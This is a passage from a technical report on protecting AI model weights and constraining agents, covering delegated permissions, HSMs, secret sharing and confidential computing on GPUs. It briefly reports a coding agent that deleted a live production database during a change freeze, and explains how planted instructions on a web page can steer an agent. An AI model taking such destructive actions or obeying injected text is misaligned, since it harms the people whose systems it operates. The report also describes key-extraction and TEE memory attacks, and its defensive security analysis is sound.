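permissions of the user ∩ permissions of the agent ∩ scope of the task

Suppose the example laboratory has a coding assistant that can read the training code and the registry. A researcher asks it why a run failed, and the task's scope is reading code. The assistant's permissions, the researcher's permissions and the task's scope all allow reading the code, so the request succeeds. If the release approver asks for the same code, the assistant's request fails because the approver isn't allowed to read it.

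Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, find that research is converging on this kind of explicit delegation. The harder cases involve delays and chains of agents. For example, an agent might queue a job on Monday for a researcher who leaves the project on Tuesday. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, propose that the system running the job check the authority again when it does so.

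If the assistant passes part of its task to a second agent, the second should get less authority. A standard signed token can't be changed after signing, so the first agent has to request a narrower token or hand over its own. *AIP* (2026) proposes a protocol for this kind of delegation and argues that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that issues every agent a certificate when it starts and deletes the identity when it stops. Its agents work for minutes at a time and shut down after five idle minutes by default, so the delay probably matters only for agents that run for only seconds.

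### Why a model can't rank the texts it reads

Delegation limits whose permissions an agent can use, but the agent can still misuse them. For example, an agent holding a researcher's token might read "delete the old checkpoints" on a web page and delete them, if the researcher is allowed to.

Developers want the model to rank its inputs, with their own instructions first, the user's next and fetched documents last. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the model receives all of these texts as one sequence of tokens. The surrounding software puts markers between them, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked text, but no separate mechanism looks up the rank of a sentence and blocks the action it asks for. An operating system, by contrast, records each program's identity in memory that the program can't write to, and checks that record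 at every system call.

A learned tendency can still reduce ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor security boundary because attackers can keep trying. If a model ignored a malicious instruction 99% of the time and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark in which none of ten defences against planted instructions proved robust.

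The check therefore has to happen outside the model, when the model tries to use a tool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a service on a separate machine that checks each tool call against the identity of the person who authorized the session. In its tests, a filter that looks for harmful text caught only half of the attacks, because the others looked like ordinary requests. For example, such a filter can't detect a request to read a file that is wrong only because the person making it lacks permission.

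*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts the tools themselves. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, and the programs that provide those tools often run with all the user's privileges. AgentBound gives each program a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, much as a phone does for apps, and blocks everything else. Software can draft these lists from the program's source code, and developers who replied to a survey judged 80.9% of the drafts correct without changes. Enforcing the lists added 0.6 ms on average.

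None of this stops an agent from misusing a permission it has. Bühler and colleagues mention a coding agent at the programming platform Replit that deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had access to the database and misread empty results. A read-only identity would have prevented the deletion however badly the agent reasoned.

### Credential brokers

An agent often needs a service that accepts only an ordinary key. If the key enters the model's input, copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, memory and generated code. A credential broker is a separate program that keeps the key out of the model's input. The agent sends its request without a key, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request only to the service the key is for. OpenSSH's monitor protects its private key in much the same way.

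In *Caging the Agents*, the broker runs in a second container beside each agent and also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. Agyn puts each secret only in the container of the tool that needs it. In both designs, an intruder in the agent's container can use the connection while the intrusion lasts but can't take the key away.

Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial broker in September 2026. From inside the agent's sandbox, they searched the program's settings, the usual credential files and its outgoing requests for a key, and sent requests to unrelated sites to see whether the broker would attach one. All 16 checks gave the secure result, and an authenticated request to GitHub still worked. A second connection failed, without leaking anything, because the broker was set to send the key in a request header and the service expected it in the web address. The test was small,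 and the product is their own company's. They also didn't test redirects, where an approved site forwards a request elsewhere, although these are an obvious way to try to steal a key from a broker.

Their own risk ratings show where a broker helps. On a scale up to 25, they lowered their rating for a user pasting a secret into a prompt from 25 to 4, for planted instructions from 25 to 12, and for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but their order makes sense, because a key that can delete a repository can still delete it when a broker holds the key.

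A broker also gathers many keys in one place, so a single breach can expose many of them. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets customers had stored for applications on its platform, and advised affected users to replace theirs. A laboratory can reduce this risk by running a separate broker for each agent and using the broker only for services that don't accept short-lived tokens.

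### Work on standards

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity and authorization among its priorities. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has also issued a concept paper on how organizations can identify, authenticate and authorize agents. According to *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), which proposes a security architecture for agents, one aim of the concept paper is to manage an agent's identity separately from the rules on what it may do, so that either can change without the other. The concept paper only proposes a project, so companies don't yet have a NIST standard to follow.

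The protocols for agent identity are unfinished. *AIP* reviews four drafts from early 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. One combines SPIFFE with OAuth, but its authorization section was still a placeholder. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), MCP now identifies an agent's software by a web address that the software's owner controls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes such an address as insufficient because it identifies the application, not the particular agent running in it.

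A laboratory that controls its own cluster can do most of this already. *AIP* lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production, and OAuth token exchange has been a published standard since 2020. It is harder when agents cross from one company's systems into another's, because the companies have to agree on whose signatures to accept and what a delegated permission means.

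## Keeping keys in hardware security modules

The SPIRE server signs every short-lived token with a private key that lasts much longer than the token. The release approver also signs with a private key, and encrypted weights are only as safe as their decryption key. These keys may stay in use for years, so programs need a way to use them without being able to copy them.

### HSMs and similar devices

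A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. It may be a card inside a server or a separate box on the network. A program logs in and sends data, and the HSM encrypts, decrypts or signs it and returns the result. OpenSSH's monitor works similarly, but it keeps its key in ordinary memory, where anyone with full control of the machine can read it.

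AWS CloudHSM rents out HSMs that each serve a single customer. Each device deletes its keys if someone breaks through the casing, and it locks a user out after a fixed number of failed logins.

A cloud key-management service puts software between the customer and the HSM. AWS KMS, for example, keeps many customers' keys on HSMs that AWS runs and shares among them. The software checks each caller's permissions and passes authorized requests to an HSM. According to AWS, a key is in plaintext only inside an HSM, for the few milliseconds an operation takes, and nobody, including AWS staff, can export it in that form. Customers still have to trust this software, because it decides which requests are authorized.

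A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that holds one machine's keys and records which software that machine started. It is too slow to handle requests for a whole cluster.

A root of trust inside an accelerator does a similar job for a single chip. Thiergart and colleagues would give each accelerator in a weight enclave its own key store, which the host machine can't read and which would include an identity key that the manufacturer builds into the hardware, for example in fuses. A laboratory might well use all of these devices, with TPMs and accelerator keys identifying individual machines and an HSM holding the keys that many machines rely on.

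### What the FIPS 140-3 levels require

Buyers usually compare HSMs by their level under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for hardware and software that handles keys. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, it takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Independent laboratories test each product, and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results. The table condenses a summary by atsec (2019), a testing company.

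| Level | Physical protection | Access | Keys that people carry in or out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | Separate roles | May be in plaintext |
| 2 | Opaque casing that shows signs of tampering | Login by role or by individual | May be in plaintext |
| 3 | Strong casing, with a response if someone opens it | Login by individual | Encrypted, sent over a trusted channel or split between people |
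| 4 | Tamper response all around the device, with defences against induced faults and abnormal voltage or temperature | Login with more than one factor | As for level 3 |

The SL5 draft requires at least Level 3 for the encryptors on links between sites. It adds that encryptors that the US National Security Agency certifies for government use may be preferable, if a company can get access to them.

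A module's overall FIPS 140 level can obscure higher ratings in individual areas. KMS was at Level 2 overall until recently, although its physical security already met Level 3 (AWS, 2025). Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* (2026) cites advice from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that the ratings in individual areas may matter more to a buyer. Entrust sells HSMs, but it acknowledges that validation covers only a particular version of a product in a particular configuration, so a firmware update or an unapproved setting can take a device outside its certificate.

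Buyers also face a backlog of products awaiting validation. On 21 September 2026 all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list. Existing systems can keep using those products, but new ones should use products validated to FIPS 140-3. In July FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 products under review and 234 in laboratory testing, while 614 had finished. A cloud provider whose new module is still awaiting validation can keep using the old one or switch early, but FedRAMP wants it to track either choice as a vulnerability.

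### Encrypting the 2 TB checkpoint

An HSM can't practically encrypt 2 TB of weights itself. Engineers use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key, inside the HSM, encrypts the first. For one of the example laboratory's checkpoints it works like this:

1. The training job asks the key service for a new data key. An HSM generates 32 random bytes and returns two copies, one in plaintext and one encrypted under a wrapping key that never leaves the HSM.
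2. The job encrypts the checkpoint with the plaintext data key, saves the encrypted copy of the key beside the file, and erases the plaintext copy.
3. Later, the evaluation account reads the file and sends the encrypted data key to the key service, along with its own token.
4. The service checks whether this account may use the wrapping key, logs the request and has an HSM decrypt the 32 bytes. This is called unwrapping.
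5. The evaluation machine receives the data key and decrypts the checkpoint into its memory.

The HSM handles 32 bytes, about one 62-billionth of the file. Microsoft recommends the same arrangement for encrypting large amounts of data. (AES-GCM, the usual encryption method, can process only about 64 GB in one operation, so the job encrypts the file in pieces. The method also reveals whether anyone has altered a piece.)

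Reading the weights now takes two permissions, one on the file and one on the wrapping key. A thief who steals a storage administrator's credential gets 2 TB of encrypted data but can't decrypt it. The same is true of the scratch copy an engineer makes after a failed run, as long as the engineer copies the encrypted file. But the example laboratory's administrator could grant both permissions, so somebody else should control the wrapping key's access rules.

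Replacing the wrapping key takes little work, since the service only has to decrypt and re-encrypt the data keys, but it doesn't help against a thief who already has a data key. Deleting the wrapping key makes every encrypted copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including forgotten ones.

After step 5, the evaluation machine holds the data key and the weights in plaintext, and an intruder there can copy both. The HSM protects the weights only while they are stored, although some key services can refuse to release a data key to software that hardware has not attested.

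Encryption can also undermine an egress limit, because a 32-byte data key crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in about a quarter of a millisecond. If the laboratory keeps encrypted backups outside the capped area because nobody can read them there, a thief who has taken a backup needs to get only the key past the cap. The encrypted copies should therefore stay behind the cap too, and a drive that leaves by courier needs its own data key.

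### Custody of signing keys

To sign a model, software hashes the file and an HSM signs the hash with the approver's private key. The laboratory would keep the SPIRE server's key in an HSM too, with a separate list of who may use that key.

In the setup AWS describes for CloudHSM, a root key stays offline and signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which an HSM holds and uses day to day. To replace the intermediate key, the laboratory uses the root key to sign a certificate for the new one. The software that checks signatures before deployment already trusts the root, so it accepts the new key, and old signatures remain valid.

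An intruder who gets one altered model signed can keep using the signature after losing access to the HSM. Because that signature looks just like a legitimate one, the laboratory has to revoke the intermediate key and re-sign every model still in service.

### Requiring several custodians

Some operations, such as using the root key or changing the rules on who can unwrap weights, are too dangerous for one person to perform alone. Quorum control requires M of N custodians, such as three of five, to act together. An HSM can enforce this by having each custodian log in, often with a smart card, and counting the approvals before it carries out the operation. The whole key stays inside the device.

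Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the key itself. It works because two points determine a straight line, but a line through only one known point could cross the vertical axis anywhere.

Take a secret of 11 and a rule that any two of three custodians can recover it. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17, a prime number. Pick a random slope, say 5, to get the line

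f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

The three shares are f(1) = 16, f(2) = 21 − 17 = 4 and f(3) = 26 − 17 = 9. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

If the first and third custodians combine their shares, they know the line passes through (1, 16) and (3, 9). Its height changes by 9 − 16 = −7, or 10 modulo 17, over a distance of 2, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. The first custodian alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits a line through (1, 16) with a different slope, and every slope was equally likely.

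A three-custodian rule uses a parabola, and an M-custodian rule uses a polynomial of degree M − 1. For a 256-bit key, the prime must be larger than 2^256.

Approval depends on the HSM counting approvals correctly, but the HSM can still restrict what the key does afterwards. Secret sharing needs no trusted device while the shares are apart, but whoever combines them holds the whole key and can use it for anything. Approval is therefore better for operations on a live key, and secret sharing suits a backup that the laboratory hopes never to need. Custodians should combine the shares inside a new HSM, not on a laptop.

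### How the protection fails

An intruder who controls a program authorized to use a key can use the key without stealing it. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, kept its signing keys in HSMs, but in 2011 an intruder still obtained more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. When signing a model, an HSM receives only a hash, so it cannot distinguish an altered model from the approved one.

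These attacks can also be very fast. Microsoft lists a limit of 1,100 unwraps a second for a common type of key in its Managed HSM. At that rate, a thief with permission to unwrap every data key could get the keys for 1,000 checkpoints in under a second. The example laboratory might unwrap a few dozen keys on a normal day, so a limit of 100 a day with an alert would barely disrupt its work and would keep a thief from decrypting most of the checkpoints.

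If an HSM's request policy is weak, an attacker can extract a key by combining requests that are each legitimate. In 2003 Jolyon Clulow described such an attack on PKCS#11, a standard HSM interface that CloudHSM supports. HSMs can wrap a key, meaning export it encrypted under another key, which is useful for backups. If key A may both wrap other keys and decrypt data, an attacker can have the HSM wrap key B under A and then decrypt the result with A, as if it were ordinary data. The HSM then returns key B in plaintext.

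The remedy is to give each key one purpose and mark keys as non-exportable unless there is a reason to export them. AWS's *Internal operations* describes a payment service that enables only the HSM functions it needs and has no way to display or return a customer's PIN in plaintext. The laboratory could go further and create a separate wrapping key for each training run, so the account for one run can't decrypt another run's checkpoints.

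**Lost quorums.** In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun its leadership election because nobody could decrypt the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key, the system needed all three parts, and one trustee had lost his. The association then changed the rule to require only two of the three parts.

If each of five custodians has a 5% chance of being unavailable, a rule that needs all five fails 23% of the time, while a rule that needs any three fails about 0.1% of the time. This assumes that absences are independent, which they aren't if the custodians all work in one office or leave the company together. A lower threshold makes it easier for dishonest custodians to collude.

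AWS backs up CloudHSM once a day, so a customer with a single device can lose any key created since the last backup. AWS recommends at least two devices in separate locations, and three for applications that must not lose new keys. It can't recover anything for a customer who loses the login credentials. Someone who only wants to do damage can also deliberately trigger the tamper response, which erases the keys.

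**Flaws in validated devices.** In 2017 researchers disclosed that a software library from the chip maker Infineon generated weak RSA keys, which let an attacker compute the private key from the public one. The library ran in smart cards and TPMs, some of them validated to FIPS 140-2. Tamper protection didn't help, because the attack didn't require physical access to the device. Updating the firmware doesn't repair existing keys, so a laboratory should keep a list of which device generated each key.

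### Costs

The hardware is cheap for an AI company. The AWS prices come from AWS, and the Google prices, in force since March 2025, come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing*.

| Service | Fixed price | Price of use |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, shared HSMs | $1 per key per month | $0.03 per 10,000 ordinary requests |
| Google Cloud, shared HSMs | About $1 per symmetric key version per month | $0.03 per 10,000 requests |
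| AWS CloudHSM, two dedicated devices | $2,380.80 for a 31-day month | None per request |
| Google Cloud, single-tenant HSM | $3,500 per month | None up to 15,000 key versions |

If the laboratory has 40 training runs, gives each its own wrapping key and saves a checkpoint of each run every hour, it makes 28,800 requests in a 30-day month. On KMS, the keys cost $40 and the requests about nine cents. Two dedicated devices cost nearly 60 times as much.

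The speed of a hardware security module rarely matters for stored weights. AWS measured about 2,000 RSA signatures a second on a pair of CloudHSM devices, while the laboratory makes only 40 requests an hour. If 10,000 serving machines restart at once and each needs a key, Microsoft's limit of 1,100 requests a second would spread them over about nine seconds. A single request normally takes milliseconds, and even a full second would add little to the 27 minutes it takes to load 2 TB at 10 Gbit/s.

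HSM delays matter more if a design sends every customer query to an HSM or makes every program log in afresh. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* reports long login delays when many clients connected at once to a newer CloudHSM device, which AWS introduced to meet FIPS 140-3. AWS fixed the firmware in December 2025.

Staff cost more than the devices. To create a root key, a laboratory holds a key ceremony, a scripted session in which custodians generate the key, receive their cards or shares and lock them in separate safes while witnesses record each step. If each ceremony and each rehearsal takes eight people one day, a laboratory that holds two ceremonies a year, with a rehearsal before each, spends 32 working days on them. There is more work whenever a custodian leaves. Customers with dedicated HSMs also need staff who understand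 the devices, because they have to manage the users and connect their own applications.

### When a managed service is enough

AWS argues that most customers who rented dedicated HSMs only to satisfy a Level 3 requirement can now use KMS, which is usually cheaper and easier to run. AWS sells both, and the argument seems right for a laboratory that already trains in AWS's cloud. The weights are in plaintext on AWS's machines during training, so moving the wrapping key to a dedicated device does little to keep the weights from AWS. The laboratory would do better to spend the money on setting narrow permissions and paying someone to read the logs.

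A dedicated HSM reduces what the provider can do with the keys. On CloudHSM, AWS has a limited login that lets it monitor the device, take encrypted backups and collect logs, but not use the customer's keys. It also can't write its own firmware for the device, because a third party maintains the firmware and AWS doesn't hold the key that signs it. For KMS, AWS controls firmware updates, under a procedure that requires several people and that an independent group within the company reviews. The difference matters most for signing keys. A provider that runs the training machines can already read the weights, but it can't sign a release unless it can also use the approver's key.

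KMS can also use keys that a customer keeps on a device in its own data centre. The customer can cut off the cloud's access by disconnecting the device, but a fault in the device also cuts off the customer's own jobs. Disconnecting it doesn't recall data keys that KMS has already issued.

A laboratory that follows the SL5 draft has to run its own HSMs inside its network, because a network with no outside connections can't reach a cloud service. A root signing key belongs offline at any security level, since the laboratory may need it only once or twice a year and an attacker can't send requests to a device in a safe.

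## Protecting weights while a model runs

An HSM no longer protects the weights once a machine has decrypted them to run the model. Confidential computing covers that stage by using hardware to hide a running program's memory from whoever controls the machine, including the company that owns it.

### Protected areas on processors and GPUs

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP each run a whole virtual machine (VM) inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Normally the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine into VMs, can read the memory of every VM it runs. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts data only inside the chip.

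Large models run mostly on GPUs, so GPUs need a protected area too. NVIDIA has sold GPUs with a confidential mode since the H100. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes how data reaches a GPU in this mode. The GPU can't read the VM's private memory directly, so the VM encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of the GPU's own memory, which is not encrypted, so calculations run at nearly full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from traffic between the processor and the GPU.

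Hiding a TEE's memory from the operator does little to protect the weights if the operator can choose which program runs inside, because that program could decrypt the weights and write them to disk. The owner of the weights therefore needs proof of which software is running before releasing the decryption key. Attestation provides this proof as a statement signed by the hardware.

### One start-up, step by step

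Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design that assumes an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. (Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular.) For the example laboratory, using a TDX processor and an NVIDIA GPU, a start-up would go like this:

1. The operator starts a confidential VM and switches the GPU to confidential mode. The VM contains a small loader program but no secrets.
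2. As the VM boots, the system hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register: new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece). This is measured boot. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value.
3. The loader creates a one-time key pair and asks the processor for an attestation report. The report contains the measurements and the one-time public key, and its signature traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a report of its own.
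4. The loader sends both reports to the laboratory's key service, along with the encrypted data key for the weights. The service checks the signatures, compares the measurements with a list of approved values and refuses any machine in debug mode.
5. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back. The host passes on the message but can't read it.
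6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the VM and encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory.
7. Customers' requests arrive encrypted. The VM decrypts them, the GPU runs the model, and the VM encrypts the answers.

If the operator changes the loader so that it saves a copy of the weights, the measurement no longer matches and the service refuses the request at step 4. Copying a genuine report doesn't help either, because only the loader that created the key pair can open the reply.

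Attestation identifies a program but doesn't prove that the program is safe. If a loader has a flaw, a correct report still leads the key service to release the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers can bring back a retired loader with a known flaw if the key service still accepts its measurements. The laboratory has to remove old measurements from the list of accepted ones as carefully as it adds new ones.

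### Dividing trust among the parties

The owner of a model often runs it on another company's machines, for customers who trust neither company with their data. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference architecture for confidential VMs, assigns controls to each party and lists what that party must not be able to reach. The table shows the four most important parties.

| Party | Controls | Relied on for | Kept away from |
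|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, approved software, rules for releasing the key | Defining what may run | The data owner's systems, stored data and logs |
| Data owner | Who may send data, where answers go, what the logs keep | Deciding which data enters the service | Decrypted weights and their keys |
| Infrastructure operator | Machines, firmware, network, storage | Keeping the service available and starting it correctly | Decrypted weights, their keys and working memory |
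| Key-release authority | List of approved measurements, key service | Applying the rules and recording each release | Administration of the machines |

Confidential computing doesn't protect availability, so the operator can still switch off the machines or block the network. A second version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for Kubernetes, divides trust the same way. Under that model, cluster administrators can't read the weights, but they can still delete the workload or refuse to schedule it.

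Under this arrangement, a machine's administrator no longer has a direct path to the weights, but anyone who can edit the list of approved measurements does. NVIDIA accordingly lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its design doesn't cover. It also excludes a malicious VM image from the model provider, flaws in the serving software, applications that log customers' data, side channels and physical attacks. If one company runs both the machines and the key service, most of the separation in the table disappears.

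### Design choices for inference

In the start-up sequence above, the weights pass through two TEEs, one on the processor and one on the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design with a TEE only on the accelerator, which obtains the key and decrypts the weights internally. The processor only forwards encrypted data, so it is no longer part of the trusted computing base for the weights, but the accelerator needs hardware that supports this. Engineers can also attach an accelerator without its own TEE to a processor's TEE. This works with a wider range of hardware, but data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the approach "is not airtight".

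The laboratory also has to decide where the key service runs. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, and some of these services can check attestation reports. However, the provider, or an intruder who takes over the laboratory's cloud administrator account, could edit the policy and decrypt the weights outside any TEE. Running the service on the laboratory's own machine removes both risks, but the laboratory then has to secure the service and verify the reports correctly itself.

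Another option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. Some current TEEs make this hard because they have no permanent storage for a key. With either of the other arrangements, a laboratory can connect the key service only when a server needs to load weights, which gives a thief fewer chances to request a key.

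Because the loader handles both weights and customers' data, neither owner wants the other to control it alone. Both can read its source code, but the person who compiles it could add something that isn't in the source. With a reproducible build, each party compiles the code and checks that the results match. A loader that works for many models needs few changes, so the parties don't have to repeat the audit for every release.

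If the provider decrypts customers' requests at the edge of its network and then forwards them to the trusted execution environment (TEE), the system protects the weights but not the requests. To protect both, the customer's software has to check the TEE's attestation report and encrypt each request so that only the TEE can read it.

### Overheads on one GPU

Published overheads for confidential computing on a single GPU range from almost nothing to more than a third of its throughput. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on one H100 in Google's cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, respectively.

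Wang and colleagues report the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the confidential figure. Their version is useful for budgeting. If confidential mode removes a fraction x of each GPU's throughput, then:

extra GPUs needed = x / (1 − x)

A loss of 17.5% therefore requires about 21% more GPUs. The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first and then testing the actual workload. For their tests, they turned off Secure Boot, which checks signatures on start-up software.

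*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a smaller loss on the H100, 4 to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model on the newer H200. *Confidential LLM Inference* also ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on CPUs alone, where TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased response times by less than 20%.

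The throughput lost to confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends heavily on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on one B200 with a standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models. With patched software, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in a test with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten other combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

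The difference comes mainly from how often the processor and GPU communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, a serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the delay adds up to about 2.2 milliseconds on a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the commands into one removes most of the delay.

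Serving programs also save time by copying results back from the GPU while they prepare the next step. In confidential mode the program has to wait for these copies, so the work no longer overlaps. On the still newer B300, Yin and Wang found that this optimization made one model slower. Turning it off with a single setting recovered 57% of the lost speed.

Loading a model is also slower. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote for confidential mode. At those speeds, loading 2 TB would take about two and a half hours with the default software and four and a half minutes with their loader. Loading on several GPUs in parallel would cut both times, but an operator who often restarts servers still needs the faster loader.

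### Overheads on several GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has to send data between GPUs, and confidential mode encrypts that traffic too. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed the direct links between four B200s by 10 to 18%. The effect on a whole model was usually smaller. When generating answers of around 2,000 tokens, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

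With answers of 256 tokens, the performance loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. Reading the prompt generates heavy traffic between GPUs, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Training involves more of this traffic and lost 10 to 13% of its performance on eight GPUs.

| Hardware | Model and conditions | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 7B and 30B models | 15.0% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
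| One B200 | 8B model, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | 72B model, patched software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300 | 120B model, limited rate of requests | 1% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | 27B and 31B models, default settings | 13–14% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | Two models that route each token to a few internal modules | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |
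| Four B200s | 229B model, patched software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | 229B model, patched software | 3%, or 14% for short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training models of about 40B | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The lowest figures for lost performance come from employees of confidential computing companies, who have an interest in reporting low losses. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, although all four also publish the cases where the technology performed badly. Most of Yin and Wang's figures are from single runs. A laboratory willing to tune its software can probably expect to lose a few per cent of performance when serving a large model, but it should budget for more until it has measured its own workload.

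Using several GPUs also leaves a gap in attestation. On the B300 system, software on the host programs the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can check the VM and each GPU, but not the switch software or the routes it sets up. Encryption on the links should limit what a wrong route would reveal, but the customer still has to trust the operator to set up the routes correctly, which isn't necessary with a single GPU.

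### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Three attacks on TEEs published in 2025 place a device between the processor and its memory, and all three exploit the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. Someone who can watch or redirect memory traffic can use these repetitions to work out secrets without breaking the encryption.

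| Attack | Equipment | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Custom device for DDR4 memory | About $50 | Read and altered protected memory under Intel SGX, and defeated attestation under AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 probe and second-hand analyser | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 probe and similar equipment | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel TDX, and reopened a leak that AMD had closed in SEV-SNP |

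(SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is the previous generation.)

Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than reading one machine's memory. A thief with the key can sign a report claiming that approved software is running in a TEE when the program is actually running outside one. At step 4 of the start-up, a key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would then release the key that decrypts the weights. The thief could extract the attestation key from a server bought for the purpose, without entering the laboratory's data centre. TEE.fail showed that the forgery also undermines NVIDIA's confidential mode, which relies on the processor's report as well as the GPU's.

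The key service can make this harder by accepting reports only from machines on a list the laboratory keeps, so the thief would need access to one of them. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related defence, in which an organization vouches for its machines.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's 2021 EPYC Milan processors. The attack extracts the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker who has the seed can make an unpatched machine appear fully updated, so the owner of the weights can't rely on the attestation report to reject machines running old firmware.

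Intel and AMD responded to the memory attacks by saying that physical access of this kind is outside their threat models, and NVIDIA also excludes it. The companies have technical reasons for this. According to *TEE Anchor*, only a change to the encryption hardware inside the processor can remove the weakness. Intel's earlier SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks because it encrypted data differently on every write, but it protected far less memory than a server needs.

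Still, a customer might easily read "protection from the operator" as including the operator's technicians. Several months before the attacks became public, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) called for threat models that include physical access. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better, since someone has to install the device. Guards are a good defence against an outside thief but a weaker one when the operator is the adversary, because the operator employs them.

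### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5 call for TEEs protected against physical attack. Since vendors exclude such attacks from their threat models, a laboratory can't meet that requirement just by buying current products and turning on confidential mode.

Thiergart and colleagues identify a second gap in the SL5 draft. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the processor, so an attack on the processor can also expose what the GPU protects. They want the accelerator to control its own isolation, even when the host has full privileges. It would block the host's access before decrypting any data, and encrypt its results before restoring that access. It would reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed.

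The draft also requires tamper protection for the accelerator's cores and memory, where data has to be unencrypted during computation. GPU memory sits in the same package as the chip, so it is probably harder to tap than memory in a removable module, but the three memory attacks don't test this.

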